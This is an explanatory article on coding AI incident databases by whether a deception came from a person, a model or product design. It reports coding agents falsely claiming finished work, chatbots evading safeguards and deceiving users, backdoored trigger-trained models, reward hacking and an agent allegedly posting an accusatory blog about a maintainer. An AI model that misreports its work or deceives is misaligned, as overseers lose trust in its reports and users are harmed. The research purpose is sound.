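# Coding AI incidents by whether humans or models originated the deception

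## AI incident databases and the three origins of deception

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or came close to causing it. Several public databases together hold thousands of these events, mostly collected from news coverage. In many of them, someone ended up believing something false. Coding these incidents by the origin of the deception means recording whether the decision or tendency to deceive came from a person using AI as a tool, the AI model itself, or the design of the product through which people use the model.

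Two cases show the difference. In a worked example of near harm from *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a fraudster clones a voice and persuades a victim to transfer money, and the transfer fails only because a bank employee intervenes. The second case is a complaint from an online forum, paraphrased in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents. A coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs commands with little supervision, reported that its work was complete. The user later discovered that one of 15 files lacked the update; the code defined a function that nothing called.

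Neither deception by people using AI nor deception by models is negligible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites a $25.6 million scam that criminals carried out with the help of AI, and *Babysitting AI Agents* counts 679 instances of agents misreporting their own actions, 10.3% of its sample.

In both the voice-clone fraud and the agent's false progress report, a machine produced the false words and a person was their target. A database that recorded only those facts would put the two incidents in the same category. A useful record would also include where the deception started, whom it misled, about what, and whose purpose the false belief served. Banks and police can act on the fraud, while the false report is mostly a problem for the agent's developer.

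### Four databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which takes submissions from anyone. It held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). People review the submissions, and both people and software classify them. Each report is one article, post or document. Several reports can cover the same incident, for which the editors write a single short record. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted just over 3,000 reports covering about 750 incidents, so a study's total depends heavily on whether it counts reports or incidents.

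Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Editors use a but-for test to decide whether a system is implicated, asking whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. "System" includes interfaces, tools, operators and workflows as well as the model, so a misleading interface can qualify as well as a misleading output.

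The editors do not rule on whether an allegation is true, and they keep speculation about motives and their own reading of anyone's intent out of the incident description. This is reasonable for a public archive that names real companies and people, but it means the description often lacks evidence of whether a human or a model originated the deception, so coders have to read the attached reports.

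The entry threshold also affects which cases are recorded as incidents. A false chatbot answer that nobody relies on is normally a product error or an "issue", AIID's term for a harm that has not yet occurred or become known. Ordinary inconvenience does not count as harm. The voice-clone case qualifies even though no money was transferred. The coding agent's false report would probably not qualify unless the missing update later broke something.

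The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to sort events in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). An OECD expert group started the monitor and develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. One language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from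 three highly ranked articles. The process reduces about 1,000 AI-related events a day to around ten incidents or hazards, though the same document elsewhere gives an average of 30.

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not is a hazard. The interrupted bank transfer is therefore an incident in the AIID and most likely a hazard in the AIM.

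The AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. News of who was behind a deception can come much later, with an arrest or an investigation, and OECD warns that late articles are likely to become separate events. A single entry in the monitor can also cover many cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for example, concerns a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of nearly 700 cases in which chatbots and agents ignored instructions, evaded safeguards or deceived people. AIID editors would treat such a study as an issue unless it identified the separate events.

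The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. It is now an open resource, independent of government and industry, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can propose an entry through AIAAIC's web form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check each proposal against the repository's user guide. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) write in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that the repository holds more than 1,500 incidents and issues, based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports. Their volunteer working group annotated entries by hand to test a new taxonomy of harms and revised the definitions where annotators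 disagreed.

AIAAIC defines an incident loosely. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its definition as a sudden event that becomes public as a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" and causes or might cause harm. The repository also has a wider scope than the other databases. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists misleading marketing among the impacts AIAAIC emphasises, so the repository is a likely place to find products whose makers describe them misleadingly.

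The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its 1,600 incidents and its definition of an incident from the AIID. A language-model pipeline from Arcola AI uses the raw reports to label each incident by risk, cause and severity. The initiative's *incident view* also lists possible causes that the model identified. Among the four databases, these causal labels come closest to coding the origin of a deception. The team has spot-checked them but has not completed a systematic validation, and it describes the resulting patterns as indicative.

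### What counts as deception

None of these definitions of an incident mentions deception, so a coder has to supply a definition of it, and the research literature has no agreed one. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition.

*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), sorts existing definitions of deception by what they require. The semantic view defines deception as asserting something false, which excludes misleading someone with true statements and includes honest mistakes. The intentionalist view, familiar from philosophy, requires that the speaker intend the listener to accept a falsehood. A game-theoretic view treats deception as a rational strategy for steering an opponent's beliefs, which presumes more rationality than many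 systems have. Chen and colleagues prefer a functional definition taken from the study of animal signals, under which a harmless fly with the colouring of a wasp deceives birds whether or not it intends to.

Their formal version has a sender and a receiver. The sender emits a signal *Y*, and the receiver forms a belief *X* and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

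- *A* brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
- *A* is a reasonable thing to do for someone who believes *X*.
- *X* is out of line with what the sender believes.

The last condition refers to the sender's belief, even though the definition is supposed to do without mental states, and it even allows *X* to be true. For coding incidents, it works better to define deception more plainly as causing someone to hold a false belief in a way that serves a goal of the deceiver.

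In the coding-agent case, *Y* is the message that the work is complete, *X* is the user's belief that it is, and *A* is the decision to accept the work and move on. The gain is harder to identify than in fraud, where the deceiver gets money. A model has only the results of its training, which rewarded some outputs over others, and a report of success may be the kind of output that earned reward whether or not the success was real.

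Coders of news reports mostly need a functional definition of deception, because an intentionalist one requires evidence that the reports seldom contain when the suspected deceiver is a model. Some researchers treat a model's written reasoning as a proxy for its intentions, but Chen and colleagues think it uncertain whether such text reveals genuine intention, and reporters rarely have it anyway. Paeth and colleagues, who work in incident reporting, call uncertainty about causes and technical details unavoidable. A functional test uses what reports are more likely to contain: what the system produced, what the person came to believe, what the person did next and who stood to gain. When the deceiver is a person, intention is often clear enough to record, as when someone clones a voice and supplies an account number for the money. That case also passes the functional test, so one definition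 can serve for people and models.

Studies of agents show that the wording of the definition makes a large difference to the count. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) finds 86 cases of deception, which it defines as an agent's unsupported claim to have taken an action or investigated a problem, regardless of goal or gain. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' clear intentions, scores deception by the steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. The case of the file that was never updated would count as deception in the first study, but would probably score nothing in the second unless there were signs of a cover-up.

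A functional test of deception still has to exclude honest error. A model that invents a citation because it has no access to the real one has made an error, even if the citation happens to please the user. Chen and colleagues count a falsehood as deception when it becomes more likely the more it benefits the system, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what people believe and do. They apply the same test to text that a model produces with indifference to the truth, which is deception only if the false beliefs reliably benefit the system. Establishing this takes repeated trials, so a coder with one news article can often say that a case fits the pattern of deception but can seldom rule out error. Where nothing in the reports suggests that the falsehood served a goal, error is the more cautious code.

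People also pass on falsehoods in good faith. A lawyer who trusts a drafting tool and files a brief with invented citations misleads the court, and the AIID records such filings as incidents. These filings may involve no deception, since the tool erred and the lawyer believed it. If the lawyer knew the citations were invented, the filing is deception originated by a person. Someone who shares a fake video believing it is real also acts in good faith, but the coder should then look back to whoever made the video.

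### Three origins and three questions

Once a coder has decided that an incident involved deception, asking a counterfactual question about each possible origin helps to classify it. These questions are working criteria adapted from distinctions in published schemes, not an established standard.

If the deception would have happened with another tool, that points to human-originated deception, in which a person decided to deceive and used AI as the means. The voice-cloning fraudster had a victim and a plan for the money, and could have used a rival cloning product, a skilled mimic or a forged email. This is compatible with the AIID's but-for test, which admits the case because the harm would probably not have come about in the same way without AI. That test concerns one particular harm, and a forged email might have failed where the cloned voice nearly succeeded. Whether the fraudster would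 have used another tool depends on the decision to deceive, which came before any software was used. The cloning tool therefore contributed to the deception but did not originate it.

If the model would have done the same for another user with the same honest task, that points to model-originated deception, in which the model misled someone although no user, developer or deployer (the person or organisation that puts the system to use) had asked it to. The task has to be honest because, if the programmer had asked the agent to fake a progress report for a client, the falsehood would have originated with the programmer. Coders cannot rerun the task, but they can look for similar cases. The 679 instances in *Babysitting AI Agents* make it unlikely that false progress reports depend on one unusual user. The AIID also tracks what it calls variants, which are separate events with the same system,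 similar causes and similar harms. Several variants involving unconnected users are about the closest thing to a repeated trial that a database can offer.

A model that deceives an honest user did not necessarily originate the deception, because developers can build it in. Starace and colleagues describe experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively whenever a particular trigger appeared. Such a model would mislead any honest user who happened to supply the trigger, but the origin is human because the people who trained it chose that behaviour. Starace and colleagues contrast this with deception that emerges although nobody specified it as an objective. Only emergent deception should be coded as originating with the model.

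Deception is design-originated if the false belief would persist with another model behind the same interface. The interface, the persona or the claims made for the product create the belief, largely regardless of what the model or the user does. Suppose a carmaker sells a driver-assistance feature under a name that promises a self-driving car. Buyers who believe the name would still believe it if the company replaced the underlying model, and they would be wrong until a replacement made the promise true. The coder has to identify a goal that the false belief served, such as sales, but does not have to prove that anyone at the company meant to mislead, which reports about products rarely settle.

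The origin of deception can differ between incidents involving the same product. A customer may mistake a support chatbot for a person because the chat window shows a first name and a photograph, and would make the same mistake if the chatbot ran on a different model. If the window shows neither and the chatbot claims to be human without being instructed to, the coder should look to the model as the origin, because another model might well have answered truthfully.

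## How existing databases classify deception

No public database has a field for the origin of a deception. Coders who want to use existing labels have to infer the origin from fields designed for other purposes. Some schemes record what caused an incident: the MIT causal taxonomy; the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy; and six "mechanisms of harm" from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Others record the harm and who suffered it: CSET's later harm taxonomy, the AIAAIC harm taxonomy, and the OECD monitor's metadata. The MIT domain taxonomy and CSET's first taxonomy mix causes and harms.

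### Entity, Intent and Timing

The MIT causal taxonomy comes closest to coding origin. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built it to sort 1,612 risks that they had extracted from 65 published documents. Each of its three fields has two main values and an "Other":

- Entity is the main cause of the risk, either a human or an AI system.
- Intent is whether the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional).
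- Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, which the team took to mean use by end users.

The starting point was a taxonomy that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016. It combines two times, before and after deployment, with four causes, which gives eight pathways to dangerous AI. Three causes are external to the system: people making it dangerous on purpose, people doing so by mistake, and its environment. The fourth, which Yampolskiy calls "independently", is internal, as when a system becomes dangerous by improving itself. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under Path B, "on purpose" and after deployment.

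To code with this scheme, Slattery and colleagues split Yampolskiy's single list of causes into two fields, one for cause and one for intent. They translated "on purpose" as external and intentional, and "independently" as internal and unintentional, so none of the eight pathways corresponded to a system that causes harm intentionally. With separate fields, however, a coder could combine any cause with any intent, including an AI system with "intentional".

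The team's coders then found "cause" too broad because it seemed to include intent and timing. They replaced it with "Actor", since in practice they were coding whichever human or AI system was the focus of a text. An expert reviewer objected that "Actor" conflated AI agents with AI tools, arguing that people use guns to kill, but guns are not actors. The team renamed the field "Entity", which avoids labeling tools as actors, but the single value "AI" still covers both tools and agents. It can include both a voice-cloning program used by a fraudster and a coding agent that misreports its own work.

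Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, without guessing at what the writers meant. This suits a literature review, but they acknowledge a drawback. Researchers who write about bias often hold developers responsible yet use phrases like "the model generates", so the coding shows AI as the cause. News stories use similar wording. A headline about an "AI scam" puts the technology first even when the article describes the people who ran the scam.

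### At least 127 incidents with the codes AI and intentional

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a proof of concept in which a language model applied the MIT taxonomies to raw incident reports from the AI Incident Database. The database's *MIT* page gives the resulting counts for 988 incidents.

| Field | Counts |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, Human 281, Other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, Intentional 416, Other 12 |
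| Timing | Post-deployment 958, Pre-deployment 22, Other 8 |

The only date on the page is 2026, in the footer. The counts are probably older than that, because the database already held more than 1,200 incidents when CSET's Hoffmann published *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* in October 2025.

The timing field does little to show where a deception originated. About 97% of the incidents are post-deployment, and the field records when the risk occurs rather than when anyone decided to cause it. If developers trained a model to deceive before releasing it, the deception would still happen after release.

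The page shows totals for each field separately, so it does not reveal how many incidents have both the codes "AI" and "intentional". The totals do set a minimum. Suppose that all 281 Human incidents and all 8 Other incidents were intentional. They would account for 289 of the 416 intentional incidents, and the rest would have to be AI incidents:

416 − 281 − 8 = 127

The true number is higher if any of the Human incidents were unintentional. Some probably were, since the definition of Entity includes a poor choice of training data as a human cause. Even the minimum is 31% of the intentional incidents and 13% of all incidents.

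The definitions do not support reading these as 127 cases in which a machine meant to do harm. Intent concerns the expected outcome of "pursuing a goal", but the definition does not specify whose goal. In its example of an intentional risk, "AI is intentionally programmed to act deceptively", so the goal belongs to the programmers. A careful coder could choose "AI" for Entity, because the AI does the deceiving, and "intentional" for Intent, because people planned it, even though the deception originated with humans, as in the trigger experiments by Hubinger and colleagues.

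The definition of Entity has a similar gap. It gives "generating harmful content" as an example of an AI cause and "improper use of AI systems" as an example of a human one. A fraud that uses a cloned voice fits both, because an AI system generated the harmful content and a person used the system improperly. A coder's choice between AI and Human may depend on how the journalist phrased the story.

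Other counts on the same page suggest that few of the 127 involve a model with aims of its own. The MIT domain taxonomy puts 261 incidents under AI system safety, failures and limitations, 253 of them in the subdomain for lack of capability or robustness. That leaves at most 8 for the other subdomains, which include AI pursuing its own goals and AI possessing dangerous capabilities. If each incident has only one subdomain, at least 119 of the incidents coded as AI and intentional fall outside those subdomains, for instance under fraud, disinformation or discrimination. Some of these could still be model-originated deception under another label, so the counts only hint at what the 127 contain.

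Slattery and colleagues coded between 8% and 10% of the risks they took from published literature as both AI and intentional, even though that literature includes speculation about future systems with hostile goals. It would be odd if machines with bad intentions made up a larger share of past incidents than of those risks. The 13% makes more sense if it includes many cases of people using AI as a tool.

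"Other" is also suspiciously rare on the AIID page, at about 1% for both Entity and Intent. Slattery and colleagues used that value whenever a risk fitted more than one option, such as both human and AI. In their coding of the literature, 20% of risks were Other for Entity and 31% for Intent. Incidents in which a person and a model both contributed are surely more common than 1%, so the automated tool seems to have coded most of them as only human or only AI.

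The MIT tracker's more recent labels come from a different pipeline. The team has compared this pipeline with expert consensus on only ten incidents, in a pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the pipeline tagged 51% of incidents as intentional, compared with 42% on the AIID page. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* lists generating deepfake videos as the most common primary purpose of the systems involved. A person usually chooses the victim of a deepfake, so one would expect a high share of intentional incidents if many of them were human-originated.

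### Deception across seven risk subdomains

The MIT domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject. Slattery and colleagues adapted it from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. The version on the AIID has seven domains and 23 subdomains, and deception could fall under at least seven of the subdomains.

| Subdomain | A deception it could hold | What else it holds | AIID incidents |
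|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 False or misleading information | A chatbot misleads a customer | Honest errors | 105 |
| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Misinformation tailored to each reader | Filter bubbles | At most 4 |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | A propaganda campaign | Surveillance and censorship | 84 |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | The voice-clone fraud | Blackmail and humiliating sexual images | 193 |
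| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | A persona leads users to think a chatbot is human | Emotional dependence, reliance on bad advice | At most 40 |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | A model hides its aims from its developers | Resisting shutdown, seeking power | At most 8, together with 7.2 |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | A model talks people into believing falsehoods | Weapons development, hacking | At most 8, together with 7.1 |

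The page lists only the five most common values of each field. The "at most" figures are the totals minus the listed counts, assuming each incident has one domain and one subdomain.

Deception is scattered across subdomains because Slattery and colleagues placed each risk in the single most relevant one, even where several applied. Their example of an overlap is AI-generated disinformation, which fits both misinformation and malicious use. A researcher who filters for 4.3 gets frauds but misses propaganda campaigns, and would probably miss a coding agent's false progress report. Selecting all seven subdomains would return between 382 and 434 incidents, including surveillance, blackmail and honest errors. It would still miss deceptions filed elsewhere, such as a phishing email that led to a data breach, which a coder might have put under privacy and security.

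Some of the categories do indicate where a deception originated. Domain 4 covers harm by malicious people, so a deception there is probably human-originated. Subdomain 3.1 covers false information that AI systems spread "inadvertently", and Slattery and colleagues explain that nobody in these cases is deliberately trying to cause harm. This rules out most human-originated deception but does not separate model-originated deception from error. They list fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that encourages sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as one source of misinformation in 3.1. If a model has learned to tell pleasing falsehoods because they earned reward, a functional definition of deception may well apply, but the case would be classified in the same subdomain as a wrong date or a misremembered citation.

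The definition of subdomain 7.1 mentions deception by AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users. Under that definition, people may have introduced the misaligned behaviour during development, for example through reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The definition of 7.2 covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failure. Neither code is enough to show that a model originated a deception.

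Slattery and colleagues suggest using the two MIT taxonomies together, which helps. Incidents coded 4.3, Human and intentional make a reasonable first list of human-originated deceptions. For model-originated deception, a researcher could collect the incidents coded AI in 3.1, 7.1 and 7.3 and then read the reports. Design-originated deception is harder to find because Entity has no value for an interface or a product claim. The nearest subdomain is 5.1, which covers people who attribute human qualities to AI systems or trust them too much, but domains 5 and 6 together contain at most 40 of the 988 incidents.

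### Schemes that record harm

CSET contributed two taxonomies to the AIID. The later one, CSETv1, is mainly about harm. According to the AIID's *CSETv1 Charts*, an AI harm requires an entity that experienced a harm event or harm issue directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The underlying framework, in CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, which is useful for near misses. Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and others then review their work. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with these classifications.

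The charts cover matters such as the economic sector, the basis of any discrimination and whether the incident happened during a test. The field closest to origin is autonomy, which has three levels:

1. The system operates with no human oversight at the time.
2. A person watches the system and can override it.
3. The system makes suggestions and a person decides whether to act on them.

Autonomy is easy to confuse with the origin of a deception. If a scammer sets up a bot that phones hundreds of people without supervision, the bot has the highest level of autonomy, but the scammer decided to deceive. An assistant that only gives advice has the lowest level of autonomy, but if it misleads its user without anyone having asked it to, the model originated the deception.

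Abercrombie and colleagues take what they call an "outside-in" view, which starts from the effects on people and society. Their AIAAIC taxonomy, which more than 25 volunteers began work on in June 2023, has nine top-level categories of harm and 69 subcategories. For a fraud, these categories describe what happened to the victim, so a loss would be described the same way whether the false belief came from a model or a misleading advertisement. The paper also lists a taxonomy by Sony researchers of harms from speech-generating models, which distinguishes affected entities from responsible ones. This is closer to what a coder of voice-clone frauds needs, but an entity can be responsible for a harm without having originated the deception. For example, a company may have to answer for false promises that its chatbot made up.

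The OECD monitor's metadata include the type and severity of harm, the affected stakeholders, the industry and the country. None of the fields the OECD lists records whether the harm came from a system's development, its use or a malfunction. That information would help coders begin to determine whether a human or a model originated the deception.

Harm fields can still narrow down the possible deceivers. If the person misled was the system's only user, that user cannot have been the deceiver, and the coder should look at the model, the product's design and the company behind it. If the victim did not use the system, as in the voice-clone fraud, the coder should suspect the user first.

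### Failures and mechanisms

CSET's earlier taxonomy, CSETv0, records severity and type of harm, and has two fields on causes. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines the "probable level of intent" from the viewpoint of the people or organisations responsible for the system. An incident is "deliberate or expected" if the system very probably behaved more or less as at least one of them expected, and an "accident" if the harm very probably came from unexpected behaviour. Because the field covers only human intent, an incident in which a model starts lying to its users and surprises everyone responsible for it is an accident.

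The other field, "causative factors within AI system", describes the type of failure. "Specification" means that the system did not behave as its designer or operator truly intended. "Robustness" covers unsafe behaviour caused by changes in a system's surroundings or inputs, and "assurance" covers systems that people could not adequately monitor or control. Specification is the most common, with 45 incidents. A coding agent that reports unfinished work as finished would fit this category, but so would a recommendation algorithm that maximises clicks when its owner wanted satisfied readers. The category could therefore include model-originated deception, but the field does not distinguish it from other specification failures.

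Pittaras and McGregor introduced the more technical Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy in 2022 to connect what a system was for, how it worked and what went wrong. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* gives its main fields as the known AI goal, the known AI technology and the known AI technical failure. These fields suit a facial recognition system that misidentifies someone better than a voice-clone fraud, in which the cloning software worked as intended. The absence of a technical failure is a clue that a person was behind the harm. When there is a failure, the taxonomy helps explain how a false statement came about, but the coder still has to work out whether the statement served a goal.

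Hoffmann's mechanisms are about the path from an AI system to harm. Three of them are intentional:

- Harm by design: developers build a system for a harmful purpose.
- AI misuse: users turn a system to harmful ends against its developers' intentions.
- Attacks on AI systems: attackers cause harm by compromising a system.

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures: a system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output.
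- Failures of human oversight: people who are supposed to supervise a system do not catch or correct its mistakes.
- Integration harm: a system works as intended but has harmful side effects where it is used.

Hoffmann derived these mechanisms from more than 200 incidents CSET had studied in depth, and tested them on a random sample of 200 from the AIID. An incident could have more than one mechanism. AI failures were the most common, with 89 incidents. In 48 others, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one for harm, since outside observers rarely know which model was involved. This uncertainty does not affect how origin is coded, because a person decided to cause harm in either case, so any deception among those 48 would be human-originated.

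The name "harm by design" could be mistaken for design-originated deception, which has no category of its own among Hoffmann's six. Hoffmann's examples of harm by design include apps for making fake nude images, and online marketplaces that allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own products. If shoppers took the rigged rankings to be neutral, they were deceived by people who had decided to mislead them. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum and that many incidents result from negligence or recklessness, but treats borderline cases as unintentional when there is no evidence of intent. Without such evidence, a persona that misled customers would probably count as integration harm.

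A driver who trusted a car too much might instead appear under failures of human oversight. Hoffmann discusses such crashes and cites the US road safety regulator's finding that manufacturers' design choices were partly to blame for drivers' inattention. The mechanism's name emphasizes the driver's role, though the product may have led the driver to trust it.

Under this scheme, model-originated deception would most likely count as an AI failure, and hence as unintentional. Under the MIT causal taxonomy, a coder who thinks the model was pursuing a goal could label the same behaviour intentional. Combining the two datasets by matching their "intentional" labels would therefore mix cases classified by different criteria.

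### Two cases in eight schemes

The table below applies each scheme to the voice-clone fraud that a bank employee stopped and, for contrast, to the coding agent's false progress report. The codes are illustrations based on the published definitions, not entries from the databases. The misuse code has a close precedent, since Hoffmann gives it to an incident in which users of the forum 4chan cloned celebrities' voices with ElevenLabs software and made them say hateful things.

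| Scheme | Records | Voice-clone fraud | Agent's false progress report |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Cause | Human, intentional, post-deployment; AI is also possible for Entity | AI, post-deployment; Intent depends on whether the model counts as pursuing a goal |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Mostly harm, some cause | 4.3 | 3.1, 7.1 or 7.3 |
| CSETv0 | Both | Deliberate or expected; near miss | Accident; specification |
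| CSETv1 | Harm | Possible financial harm | No harm unless the missing update broke something |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | Technical cause | Speech generation; no technical failure | Code generation by a language model; technical failure |
| AIAAIC harm taxonomy | Harm | The victim's possible financial loss | Lost time or damage to the user's project, if any |
| OECD monitor | Harm | Hazard; possible harm to property | Hazard at most |
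| CSET's six mechanisms | Cause | AI misuse | AI failure |

CSETv0's intent field and the six mechanisms separate the two cases most clearly. The harm schemes also code them differently, but only because the fraud threatened someone's savings and the false report wasted a programmer's time. If a company's chatbot had persuaded the same victim to send the same sum without being told to, the harm would have been the same as in the fraud, but the deception would have originated with a model instead of a person.

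### Earlier counts of intent

Researchers coded intent in the AIID before anyone applied the MIT taxonomy to it, and they found intent much less often. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed the 92 incidents then in the database and found some degree of malicious intent in 8. In three of the 8, social media users or creators manipulated AI systems into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Hackers fooled a biometric scanner in one case and stole cryptocurrency in another. In a sixth, someone used AI-generated video and audio to misrepresent a public official. Of the eight, only this sixth case is plainly a human using AI to deceive other humans.

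According to Williams and Yampolskiy, AI could be seen as the malicious agent only in the remaining two cases. In one, a video-game AI exploited a bug to overpower human players, and in the other, Wikipedia bots fought over each other's edits. Williams and Yampolskiy trace both cases to goals that put the systems in opposition to others, and note that the bots were expressing the competing wishes of their human creators. So even in these cases, the AI's hostility came from the task people had given it.

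Their paper also mentions an older classification with four kinds of agency: accidental, negligent, innocuous and malicious. Most of the later schemes lack a category for negligence, which would help classify products whose makers did not intend to mislead anyone but ignored obvious signs that customers misunderstood them.

In CSETv0, annotators marked 4 of 100 incidents as deliberate or expected and 72 as accidents. The evidence for the other 24 was too thin or contradictory to decide. The share of intentional incidents was therefore 4% in CSETv0, compared with 9% in 2021 and 42% on the AIID's MIT page.

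Differences in wording explain some of the gap between these figures. The expected outcome of pursuing a goal is a broader criterion than malicious intent, because it could include a company's lawful but harmful decision. But CSETv0's definition was also broad, so the incidents themselves must have changed. The early AIID contained few deepfakes, and the database later took in many frauds and fakes made with generative AI. The coders also changed, from people to a language model that rarely answered "Other". Because of these differences, the figures cannot be treated as a trend.

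### Several taxonomies for one set of incidents

The AIID currently lists three applied taxonomies: CSETv1; Goals, Methods, and Failures; and the MIT taxonomy. Outside groups contribute them and remain responsible for their content, but each must meet the database's standards for quality and completeness. Paeth and colleagues present the CSET framework as an example of what annotation can do, not as a solution to the database's annotation problems.

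There is a good case for hosting the schemes separately. An engineer who wants to prevent a failure needs to know the technical cause, while a consumer protection agency may care more about who lost money, so CSET advises users to customise its harm framework to their own interests and the limits of their data. Separate hosting also keeps the reports apart from any one interpretation of them. Conflicting labels can be informative too. If the MIT labels for an incident are AI and intentional but a CSET annotator called it an accident, someone should check the reports to see whose intention the MIT label refers to.

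Slattery and colleagues argue the opposite about taxonomies in general. They think the number of competing schemes makes research very hard to integrate, and they designed their own as a common frame of reference. The AIID partly supports this concern, since "intent" means different things in different taxonomies and their coverage is uneven. CSET's annotators had classified 214 incidents by hand when Paeth and colleagues wrote, while the automated MIT page has 988, so researchers can compare the two schemes only on incidents that both cover.

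A single scheme would fix the coverage but would probably not record origin any better. Even with the MIT taxonomy, the most widely applied of the three, coders cannot use the Entity and Intent fields to distinguish a model that deceives from a person who deceives with a model. Adding origin as a separate taxonomy seems more practical than redefining fields that other researchers already use. Coders could use the existing labels as leads, but the new field would need its own definitions, including a value for cases where the reports leave the origin unclear.

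## Recognising deception that a person carried out with AI

Human-originated deception is usually the easiest kind to recognise, because someone who deceives for gain needs a victim and often a way to collect money. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists two Florida cases in which scammers reportedly generated pictures of a missing dog and asked its owners to pay a vet. Even without knowing who the scammers were or what software they used, a coder can tell that a person decided to deceive the owners.

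### Evidence for a human code

Three kinds of evidence in a report can support coding the deception as human-originated: an identifiable deceiver or beneficiary, a prompt or tool chosen in order to deceive, and content aimed at a chosen victim. Few reports contain all three kinds, and the three are not equally strong evidence.

The most direct evidence that a person carried out the deception is a record that names the deceiver. In one AI Incident Database record, a Florida nurse reportedly spent two days in jail for violating a no-contact order after an ex-boyfriend produced text messages, purportedly AI-generated, that seemed to come from her. Coders should record who believed a falsehood separately from who was harmed by it, because these can be different people, as when the authorities believed the messages and the nurse was jailed.

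The deceiver can also be an organisation. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) reports that the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, used deepfake videos that misrepresented candidates. A coder who knows the sponsor knows who decided to use the videos, but still has to check whether they were labelled clearly enough that viewers were unlikely to believe them.

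An identifiable beneficiary is weaker evidence of human deception than an identifiable deceiver. For example, a politician benefits from a fake video of a rival even if a stranger made it. The benefit is stronger evidence when someone prepared to receive it, such as by opening an account for a victim's money.

Prompts can reveal a great deal about intent, but the people who see them are mostly AI providers and investigators, and seldom reporters. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a catalogue of 289 reported cyberattacks, includes recovered prompts and providers' usage data among the evidence for its highest grade, "confirmed". Without a prompt, a coder can look at how someone used the output. Atherton's list includes a ChatGPT-generated picture of a nonexistent "homeless man" that someone used in false reports of burglary and sexual battery. A person might request such a picture as a joke, but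 there are few innocent reasons to give it to the police as evidence.

Choosing a tool with few honest uses, such as a platform built to run scams, is strong evidence of a user's aims, whereas choosing a general-purpose chatbot is weak evidence.

Targeted content is persuasive evidence that a person originated the deception when it depends on knowledge of the victim, like the pictures of the missing dogs or a clone of a daughter's voice. Such evidence used to be nearly conclusive, but agents can now pick targets too. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April describes a coding agent called MJ Rathbun that allegedly published a personalised, accusatory blog post about a volunteer who maintains the software library Matplotlib, after the agent's proposed code change was closed. Whether or not the post deceived anyone, a named target no longer rules out a model as the origin.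 If an agent could have chosen the target, the coder should look for a person's instructions before coding the deception as human-originated.

### When the perpetrator is unknown

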